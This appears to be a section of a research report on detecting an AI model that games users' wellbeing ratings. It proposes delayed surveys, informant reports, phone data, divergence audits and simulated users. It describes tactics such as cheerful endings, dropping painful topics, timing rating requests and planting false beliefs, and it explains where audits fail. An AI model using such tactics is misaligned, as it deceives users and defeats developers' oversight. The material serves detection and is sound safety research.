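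The National Academies also point out that taking part in a wellbeing survey is itself an intervention. Someone who rates their life every few weeks may begin to think about it differently. If users of all versions are surveyed on the same schedule, most of this effect should cancel out, which is another reason to compare versions instead of watching one group's scores over time.

### A recommended protocol

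A developer that wants to know whether a new version of its assistant improves people's lives could proceed as follows.

1. Ask for consent outside the chat, explain how the answers will be used, and let people change their minds at any time.
2. Collect a first life-satisfaction rating through the channel that later surveys will use.
3. Randomly assign people to the old or the new version, and keep them on it for at least six weeks.
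4. Draw at random who will get a survey and when, between two and six weeks after assignment, across all days of the week and waking hours. Ask nobody more than four times a year.
5. Keep the schedule and the messages out of the assistant's reach, including in any inbox it can read.
6. Have an independent team send the survey, beginning with one or two neutral questions and then the OECD's question in its exact wording.
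7. Compare the versions after adjusting for the first ratings. Check reply rates among people who started out with low ratings, and pay a random sample of those who did not reply to answer.
8. Use the result to evaluate the versions, and check it against evidence other than people's own ratings before making it part of any reward.

The delay is the most important of these steps because it addresses the effect of mood directly and has few drawbacks beyond the wait and the missing replies. A small developer that can't manage the rest should at least stop asking at the end of a chat. It should also accept that a few hundred answers are too few to detect a difference of a tenth of a point between versions.

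No published study appears to have tested this protocol, or any of its main parts, on an assistant trained to raise the ratings. The evidence for delays, random sampling and neutral openings comes from surveys and from chatbots that were not trained on the answers. It is unknown how quickly the effect of a chat on a life-satisfaction rating fades, whether a hidden schedule prevents an assistant from preparing users for the question, and whether training would change who replies. The first of these would be the easiest to measure. A developer could randomly assign users of an existing assistant to rate their lives immediately, three hours or a day after a chat, without training on the answers.

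## Can other people's reports and users' behaviour check the ratings?

Even carefully timed surveys rely on answers from people who have been talking to the assistant. A husband or close friend who has never used it can give a separate account of the user's life, and a phone records some of what the user does. If users' ratings rise but these accounts and the recorded behaviour stay the same, the developer should suspect that the assistant is gaming the ratings.

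An informant report is a rating of someone's wellbeing by a person who knows them. In the earlier equation, users' own ratings differ between two versions of an assistant by ΔL + aΔM + bΔC. Their informants' ratings should differ by about wΔL, where w is the share of a real change that informants notice. Informants' moods also affect their ratings, but this does not bias the comparison if the developer assigns users to versions at random. The check is strong if w is close to 1 and becomes useless as w approaches 0.

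Psychologists who test happiness courses have a similar problem, because participants want and expect to become happier. Heintzelman, Kushlev and colleagues, who tested a 12-week course in *ENHANCE*, recommend reports from people who know the participants as one safeguard. Another safeguard is to test how easily people recall good and bad events, but that would be a poor check on an assistant that keeps reminding users of good ones.

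### How well do informants agree with the person?

Self-ratings and informant ratings of wellbeing had an average correlation of 0.42 across 44 samples with 8,897 people. In *Most People's Life Satisfaction Matches Their Personality Traits*, Mõttus, Realo and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.48 for life satisfaction among 20,886 Estonian adults using three questions, and 0.36 to 0.42 using single questions. The single-question correlations are stronger than they look, since people's own answers to a single life-satisfaction question on two occasions correlate at only about 0.6.

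*The Validity of Well-Being Measures* (2019) studied 335 families and estimated that self-ratings and informant ratings were equally valid, with about a third of the variance in each reflecting actual wellbeing. However, the estimate relies on agreement within families, and a whole family can be wrong about one of its members.

Agreement between self-ratings and informants' ratings is higher for older people and when researchers use several informants or questions. It is also higher for life satisfaction and happiness than for positive feelings, and lowest for negative feelings, which are easier to hide. Informants may therefore be least useful for detecting worry or sadness. Loneliness seems to be more visible. In *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?*, self-ratings correlated at 0.49 to 0.61 with the combined ratings of several informants.

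Romantic partners are often the best judges of private traits such as emotional stability. According to research reviewed in *Self–other agreement in personality development in romantic couples*, by Lenhausen, van Scheppingen and Bleidorn, agreement between self-ratings and partners' ratings improves mostly in the first few months of a relationship, so a partner of one year may judge these traits nearly as well as a partner of twenty years.

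Users will usually choose informants who like them. *Self-, other-, and meta-perceptions of personality*, a study of employees rated by colleagues they had picked, compares such reports to letters of recommendation. This bias matters little when comparing two versions of an assistant, because friendly informants raise both averages. Users should name their informants before the developer assigns each user to a version, so that the version can't affect whom they choose.

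### Do informants notice change?

An informant can give an accurate rating just by knowing that someone has always been cheerful. To check an assistant, informants must also notice when a person's wellbeing changes. The closest evidence comes from studies of personality, which Lenhausen and colleagues review alongside their own.

| Study | People | Period | Correlation between self-reported and informant-reported change |
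|---|---|---|---|
| Watson and Humrichouse | 301 newlywed couples | 2 years | −0.01 to 0.20 |
| Lenhausen and colleagues | 255 couples | 1.5 years | 0.51 for emotional stability, 0.36 for agreeableness |
| Oltmanns and colleagues | Older adults | 6.5 years | 0.53 to 0.88 |

The newlywed study compared only two ratings from each person, so random error probably lowered its correlations. The other two studies fitted trends to three or four ratings. But the estimate of 0.51 is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.87). All three studies also lasted far longer than the six weeks or so that a developer might wait.

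Informants can notice a change within three months if it is visible enough. In *Overcoming Addictions, a Web-Based Application, and SMART Recovery*, a trial of support for problem drinkers, 97 partners and other close contacts confirmed a large fall in drinking. The two sources agreed less at six months, when the contacts thought the share of days without alcohol had risen from 76% to 85% since the three-month survey, while the drinkers reported no change from 70%. The informants were more optimistic than the drinkers, so a gap between the two sources does not always mean that people are overrating themselves.

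No study appears to have tested whether informants notice changes in life satisfaction over a few weeks. A reasonable guess from the personality evidence is that w is between 0.2 and 0.5.

Informants are also less independent than they seem. Lenhausen and colleagues point out that partners may agree about a change because one has told the other about it. If an assistant convinces a user that her career is going well, she may convince her husband. If he also uses the assistant, the developer should look for another informant or assign the whole household to one version.

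### What phones can detect

A behavioural marker, such as sleeping or seeing friends, does not depend on anyone's opinion. *OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could tell from phone and wristband data if a student's symptoms had improved, stayed the same or worsened. The model compared records of sleep, activity, movement between places and phone use from two fortnights at least 50 days apart. The rival models had not been trained on data from any of the students tested.

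| Symptoms and dataset | Students tested | Always guessing "stable" | Best trained model | OAK-Mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, GLOBEM | 124 | 45% | 47% | 56% |
| Depression, College Experience | 40 | 40% | 48% | 52% |
| Anxiety, GLOBEM | 124 | 42% | 44% | 45% |
| Anxiety, College Experience | 40 | 35% | 47% | 48% |

The best result beats always guessing "stable" by 11 percentage points, but is still wrong for 44% of students. The margin of error is about 9 points with 124 students and 15 points with 40, so most of the other gains could be due to chance. The model's input also included each student's first questionnaire score. Students who start with severe symptoms have more room to improve, which could explain some of the model's accuracy.

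Models trained on one group often fail on another. *PULSE* (2026), a paper on support for cancer survivors, cites a test of 18 algorithms on four datasets in which many results on a new dataset were near chance. One reason is that the same behaviour means different things for different people. For example, 500 steps may indicate a bad day for a postman and a good one for someone recovering from surgery.

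Errors about individuals matter less when a developer compares two versions of an assistant, because only the averages need to be right. But a marker that is weakly related to wellbeing will hardly change when wellbeing improves. If it changes by a fifth as many standard deviations as wellbeing does, the developer needs 25 times as many people to detect the improvement as they would if they measured wellbeing directly.

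Poh, Liao and colleagues (2025), all at Google, tried a more direct marker in *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being*. They recorded 233 American adults for a week through their phones' front cameras and used a model to measure how much each person smiled. Smiling was lowest on Monday and highest on Sunday, and its weekly pattern had a correlation of 0.92 with happiness in a national poll. That correlation rests on seven daily averages from two different sets of people, so it shows that smiling and happiness vary similarly over the week, but not that smiling identifies which people are happy. The camera also ran only while people were using their phones, so in a test of an assistant, some of the smiles would be reactions to what the assistant said.

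### Leaving a job or a partner

People's later decisions are harder to fake than a cheerful answer. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used about 700,000 survey observations from Germany, the UK and Australia to compare people's satisfaction scores with what they did next. People who gave low scores for their home, partner, job or health were more likely to move, separate, change job or go to hospital within the following year. In 9 of 12 comparisons, the satisfaction score alone predicted these events better than income, education, marital status and other circumstances combined, though usually by a small margin.

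If an assistant raises job-satisfaction ratings only by putting users in a good mood when they answer, they should quit their jobs as often as before. But if it has persuaded them that a bad job is a good one, they may stay, and their staying will seem to confirm the false rating. Behaviour can also make real help look like a failure, as when an assistant helps someone leave a violent partner and the breakup is counted as a sign of dissatisfaction.

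Events such as leaving a job are too rare to guide quick decisions. Suppose 10% of users leave their jobs each year, and a rise in satisfaction would cut this to 9.3% (both figures are invented). A developer would need to follow about 28,000 users per version of the assistant for a year to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

### Why not analyse the chat?

Chats are the most easily collected record of how users are doing, but they are a poor check on the ratings because users' tone tends to move towards the assistant's. The assistant also influences which topics come up. For example, a user may stop mentioning her debts if she has learned that the assistant changes the subject when she does.

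Messages to friends would be better evidence, although many people now use an assistant to write those too. *Behavioral Indicators of Loneliness* (2025), which used phone data to predict students' loneliness, suggests also using the text on people's phones. Collecting that text would be a serious further intrusion by a company that already holds its users' chats.

### A divergence test

Suppose a developer randomly assigns users to an old or a new version of its assistant. After six weeks, users of the new version rate their lives 0.3 SD higher, or about 0.45 points. The two groups have the same hours of sleep, daily steps and ratings from informants.

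The meaning of this result depends on w. If the improvement is real and w is 0.5, informants should report a rise of 0.15 SD. With 700 informants per version, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting it. If w is 0.2, they should report a rise of only 0.06 SD, and the chance of detecting it falls to 20%. Restoring the 80% chance would take about 4,400 informants per version.

Suppose the developer initially thinks gaming and real improvement are equally likely. If the cause is gaming, the informants' ratings will show no significant difference 95% of the time. If the improvement is real, they will show none 20% of the time when w is 0.5, and 80% of the time when w is 0.2. Finding no significant difference therefore makes gaming nearly five times as likely as real improvement when w is 0.5, but only 1.2 times as likely when w is 0.2.

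Recruiting informants is also hard. Mõttus and colleagues analysed fewer than 29% of the 73,266 Estonian speakers who completed the survey they used, mostly because the others had no informant who took part. At that rate, getting 700 informants per version would require about 2,500 users for each. The people left out were 0.14 SD less satisfied with their lives. An assistant's loneliest users may have nobody to name as an informant, so the check could miss the people most at risk.

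The developer can then collect further evidence to separate the possible explanations.

| Explanation | Next measurement | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming through mood or recent topics | Users' own ratings after a break from the assistant | The rise disappears |
| Gaming through false beliefs | Specific facts, such as debts and hours worked | Ratings stay high but the facts have not improved |
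| Real change that others cannot see yet | Informants and markers again after three and six months | They begin to rise |
| Real change that stays private | Users' feelings at random moments | Worry falls throughout the day |
| Insensitive checks | Informants of users whose lives clearly changed, for example by finding work | They report no change either |

The developer should start with the last measurement, for which it may already have the data. If informants do not notice when a user finds work after a year of unemployment, the developer cannot conclude anything from their failure to report an effect of the assistant.

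In *Digital Intervention for Problematic Smartphone Use*, all ten participants reported better wellbeing during the programme and eight reported better sleep, but their Fitbit wristbands showed no significant overall change in how long they slept. They may have reported better sleep because they expected it, or they may have slept more soundly without sleeping longer. Some people's recorded sleep ranged from two hours a night to twelve, so the study could easily have missed an extra half hour. How often people woke would have been a better check than how long they slept.

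### Should the checks become rewards?

Informant ratings and behavioural markers are useful partly because nobody has been trying to raise them, so training an assistant on them directly could make them less informative, even if they are harder to game than users' own ratings. People who feel well tend to walk more, for example, so step counts carry some information about wellbeing. But an assistant rewarded for steps could nag users into walking, which would raise the counts whether or not anyone felt better. An assistant rewarded for informant ratings could encourage users to tell their partners good news and keep quiet about their worries. The partners would then give higher ratings while knowing less about how the users were doing.

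Using the checks only for audits avoids most of this, because audit results do not determine which conversations the assistant is trained to repeat. The assistant then never learns directly from some of the best evidence about its users' lives, but this loss is small, because informant reports and yearly records of job changes are too scarce and arrive too slowly to train on.

Audits also become less reliable if a developer keeps trying until a version passes. If an audit catches 80% of the versions that game their ratings, and a developer submits ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The developer should therefore limit the number of attempts, publish the failures and reserve at least one check that it hasn't used in earlier decisions. When an audit finds a divergence, the safest response is to stop using the self-rating as a reward until someone has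 explained it. Adding the informants' ratings to the reward would also make them less reliable as a check.

### Privacy and the user's own view

Informants have to consent separately, as they did in the Estonian study. Asking them for a rating can also reveal something about the user. A user could be in danger if a controlling partner learned that she was confiding in an assistant. Users should choose their own informants and be free to name nobody, and the request should not mention the user's chats. The informants' answers should go to an independent team and never reach the assistant or the user.

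Phone data can reveal visits to a clinic or a lover. The phone can reduce this risk by calculating daily totals and sending only those. In the smiling study, the phones recorded only when they detected a face, cropped out the background, and sent nothing until the participant had reviewed it. Participants had to delete clips that showed other people. They had agreed to general research but did not know that anyone would study their smiles. This kept the smiles natural, but it would be a poor model of consent for a commercial assistant. Poh and colleagues warn that this technology could serve surveillance or manipulation.

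Users sometimes judge their own lives more accurately than informants do. In *Child and Adult Factors Related to Quality of Life*, autistic adults rated their social lives at 70 out of 100 on average, while informants' ratings averaged 56. For psychological quality of life, the averages were 72 and 63. Only about 22 of the adults rated themselves, compared with about 45 informants, but informants gave similar ratings to adults who could answer for themselves and adults who could not. A parent may assume that someone with few friends is lonely when that person is content with a quiet life. Families can also disapprove of a choice that makes someone happier, such as leaving a religion or a marriage.

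A user's own considered view of her life should normally prevail over other evidence, especially about private feelings such as pain or worry. A developer can still run the divergence test, because it compares averages between versions and does not overrule anyone's rating. But the developer should not let the assistant tell a user that her sister thinks she is less happy than she says.

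## Can simulated users reveal this behaviour before release?

Developers would rather find out that an assistant games ratings before real users talk to it. A trial with real users takes weeks and tens of thousands of invitations, and a manipulative version will manipulate everyone assigned to it. A simulated user, which is a language model playing a human user, can chat with the assistant and rate the imaginary life of the person it is playing within minutes, without harming anyone.

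Simulated users also allow comparisons that are impossible with people. A developer can put the same simulated user through two conversations that differ only in the last message, because the user starts the second with no memory of the first. The developer also writes the user's life story. If the user's job, debts and marriage are the same after the chat as before, a higher rating must come from her mood, what the chat brought to mind or a change in how she sees her life.

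### What a valid test requires

The test works only if simulated ratings respond to a conversation as human ratings do, shifting with mood, question order and salient topics in the same direction and by about the same amount.

In the café example, the happy memory raised an immediate rating by 0.10 points and the useful advice lowered it by 0.04. If simulated users gave mood five times its human weight, the changes would be +0.50 and −0.20. The developer would find the right tactic but overestimate its effect fivefold. If simulated users ignored mood, the two policies would look the same. A mixture of errors could be worse, because simulated users who overreacted to cheerful endings but ignored politics would lead the developer to work on the endings while the assistant learned to avoid explaining elections.

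Simulated users can give realistic ratings on average and still fail to reveal this behaviour. A program that always answered 7 would nearly match the American average of 6.8 that Gallup reported for 2008, but no conversation would change its answer.

### How well do models predict people's answers?

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on data from 64,000 people in 64 countries. Each model was given a person's age, income, health, country and other circumstances, and had to predict their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. The predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression, which had the advantage of being trained on other people's answers to the same survey.

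The models also understated the differences between countries. After adjustment for personal circumstances, actual differences from the United States ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points, while the simulated differences mostly fell between −0.5 and +0.5. The models' errors were largest for people who rated their lives 4 or lower, who are the users a developer would most want to protect.

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories, and the model's choices helped to predict people's. But these choices concern L, a person's considered judgement of their life. Gaming depends on a and b, the weights of mood and context, and a model could estimate L well but a and b badly.

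In a more relevant experiment, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A model then answered survey questions as each person. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports that in the original version of the study, the simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later.

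A revised version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Given both the interview and other survey answers, the model matched 72.8% of people's answers, while people matched 79.5% of their own. With only a demographic profile, it matched 60.4%, barely better than always choosing the most common answer (59.3%).

The same people and their simulations also took part in five published experiments. The simulations exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2 when given demographic profiles and 4.9 when given the full information. A mood effect of 0.15 SD, exaggerated by a factor of 8.2, would appear as 1.2 SD, about what the two-room study found in 1987 with 22 participants.

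The simulated users did better at ranking the effects. With full information, simulated and human effect sizes correlated at 0.92, but because there were only five experiments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to nearly 1. *AI as Respondent*, by Peng, Aassve and Cavalli, gives some further support. In survey experiments on family ideals with about 11,000 people in China and the United States, five models broadly reproduced the direction and rank order of the human effects.

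### Do models show human order effects?

According to *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases* (2025), Tjuatja and colleagues were among the first to test systematically, in 2024, whether models share people's habits in answering surveys, such as agreeing with whatever a question states. They found that better assistants do not necessarily simulate people better.

Only one study appears to have tested how question order affects a model's life-satisfaction answers, and the model it used is long out of date. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the relationship and life-satisfaction questions about 1,000 times, half in each order. They measured the order effect with Cohen's q, the difference between two correlations after a standard transformation. The effect was 0.48 in the original human study, −0.07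 in *Many Labs 2* and 0.06 for GPT-3.5 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18).

GPT-3.5 therefore did not reproduce the famous effect, but it did not resemble people either, because its higher relationship ratings tended to come with lower life ratings. The prompts described no particular person, so the answers varied only because the model picks words partly at random. The first question had no relationship, real or invented, to bring to mind.

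Later models show strong order effects in some tasks where people show little or none. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), order accounted for 12% of the variation in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgements and 27% in GPT-4o's, compared with 0.2% among people. In a housing experiment reported in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), question order shifted one measure by 0.10 to 0.37 in four models and by 0.04 among people. The human estimate was imprecise, and only the two largest model effects fall outside its margin of error.

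The order of the answer options matters too. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) describes a small check in which reversing the options changed one model's age gap from 0.5 to −1.7. A developer who simulated lonely users with that model could reach opposite conclusions about whether old or young people are lonelier, depending on the order of the options.

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) looked inside 22 open models for the source of such effects. Each model answered pairs of yes/no questions, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding, with its first answer fixed in advance. In every model, the first answer changed the second through an internal signal that Armstrong could locate and largely remove. The models' use of that signal was much less stable. In one model, changing only the standing instructions reversed the effect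 of the mechanism that uses it. Rewording the instructions for simulated users might therefore change their order effects without the developer knowing.

No published study appears to have given simulated users happy or sad memories and then asked them to rate their lives. The closest study is *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023), in which placing anxious text before an anxiety questionnaire changed models' scores. This is weak evidence about life satisfaction, because a model may just continue in the tone of the preceding text.

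### A replication test

A developer could run the missing experiments itself by creating a few thousand varied profiles, putting each through both versions of a classic experiment in separate runs, and comparing the results with those of the large human studies rather than the original experiments.

| What comes before the life rating | Famous result | Result to match |
|---|---|---|
| A happy or sad memory | Differences of 1 SD or more | About 0.15 SD |
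| A sunny or rainy day | About 1 SD | Close to 0 |
| A question about dating | Correlation rises from −0.01 to 0.66 | Much weaker, according to other researchers' order experiments |
| A question about one's relationship | Correlation rises from 0.32 to 0.67 | Correlation falls slightly, from 0.44 to 0.38 |
| Questions about politics | Average falls by 0.6 points | The same, since the original study was large |

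The test needs the political questions because, without them, simulated users who never reacted to anything would nearly pass. These questions can also show whether the right simulated users react. A question about the country's direction lowered ratings only among people who disapproved of that direction, so simulated users who approve should give about the same ratings with or without it.

The developer should compare the spread of the ratings as well as the averages, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model or its instructions. It can't require much precision on mood, because the effect in humans could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.24 SD.

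A model may also pass because its training data included reports of the replications. The developer therefore needs new questions about things people dislike but seldom consider when they judge their lives, perhaps parking fines or airline fees, and must also ask real people these questions. With a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting an effect of 0.3 points would take about 700 people per group. This would cost little compared with a full trial, and none of the participants would have to talk to a manipulative assistant.

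### Repeating the textbook

A model trained on hundreds of summaries of the 1983 weather study may lower its rating when a user mentions rain. This mostly produces false alarms, because textbooks tend to present famous effects as larger than they are in practice. The simulation can also miss a tactic that nobody has written about.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that models repeat widely cited but weak findings, and one of their experiments shows how this could happen. They gave models fabricated research papers claiming, for example, that people who listened to unicorn voices were more satisfied with their lives and people with a dinosaur companion were less satisfied. Three of the four models changed their predictions to match, even for similar statements that the papers had not mentioned. When the papers reported the opposite effects, the models predicted those instead. Claude 3.5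 Haiku's predictions moved in the same direction as the other models', but the change was not statistically significant.

Telling the model that mood effects are small would not solve the problem, because the test would then measure what the developer had told the model. A correction can also change predictions it was not aimed at. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues told Claude that life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa, its predictions for that region improved, but its predictions for other regions also changed.

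### Too little variety

Simulated people tend to give more similar answers than real people do. In the experiment by Park, Zou and colleagues, the answers of simulated people built from demographic profiles had only 70% of the human standard deviation. Using full interviews and surveys raised this to 87%. In the earlier GPT-3.5 study, at least 99% of runs gave the same answer to a central question in 6 of 14 experiments. Small recent models can still behave this way. Kang (2026) tested one in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, and it put almost all its probability on a single answer in 17 of 18 question pairs, and in 7 of 8 when it played a survey respondent.

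Simulating only typical users mainly causes testers to miss problems. Suppose a warm ending raises the ratings of 2% of users by 2 points and does not affect the rest. A test on a thousand versions of the typical user would show no effect. The models that Williams and colleagues trained could target a minority of that size only because the simulation included such users.

Low variety can also cause false alarms if the developer measures effects in SDs. If the simulated users' SD is 70% of the human SD, the same change in points looks 1.4 times as large, so reporting effects in points is safer.

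Profiles based on interviews help, but they are costly to collect. Park, Zou and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or about $63,000 in total. A developer could reuse the profiles for many tests, but would hold a record of two hours of intimate conversation with each person.

### The wrong reaction to flattery

Tests with simulated users will raise false alarms if those users rate flattery more highly than real people do, and will miss real problems if they rate it less highly. No study seems to have measured which error is more common for life-satisfaction ratings. The closest evidence comes from customer service.

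Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 kinds of simulated user ask the same assistant for help with 165 tasks, such as changing a flight. The simulated users were too cooperative, and tended to change course quietly instead of objecting when the assistant made a mistake. They also rated the assistant too generously. As a simulated user, GPT-5.1 gave overall scores that were too high by 18% of the scale, equivalent to 1.8 points on a scale from 0 to 10. More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically.

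If life ratings were inflated by that much, a simulated user that should answer 7 would answer 8.8, leaving little room for flattery to raise the rating. The developer could then miss the flattery even if compliments strongly affected simulated users. To check for this, the developer could show people and simulated users the same conversations with and without a compliment at the end, and compare how much the compliment raises each group's ratings.

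### Finding tactics and measuring them

Simulated users are already good enough for finding tactics worth investigating. A developer can run the old and new versions of an assistant through thousands of identical situations and count how often each brings up a proud memory, drops a painful subject or asks for a rating after good news. Most of these counts don't depend on the simulated ratings. The ratings can then help the developer decide which tactics to test on people first.

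As a made-up example, suppose that 10 of 100 unusual habits would raise real users' ratings, and that simulated users respond to 7 of those 10 but also to 27 of the other 90. The simulation would flag 34 habits, and only 7 of them would work on real users, but testing 34 is much easier than testing 100. The simulation would also miss 3 habits that do work, so finding nothing in simulation would not justify skipping the trial with real users.

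Simulated users are not good enough for estimating how many people a tactic works on, or how strongly. Dividing the effects measured with them by 4.9 would not help, because that figure is a median from five unrelated experiments and the errors do not all go in one direction. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), an assistant completed none of the hardest shopping tasks for simulated users but 31% of them for Americans. On a group of easier tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and 39% with people. Changing only the model that played the user, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, raised the assistant's overall success rate from 67% to 76%.

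Simulated users also cannot show how long a lift in mood lasts. A developer can tell one that a week has passed, but its rating is then only a prediction of how a person would feel by then. The value of a delayed survey depends on how quickly moods fade, which developers can only measure in real people.
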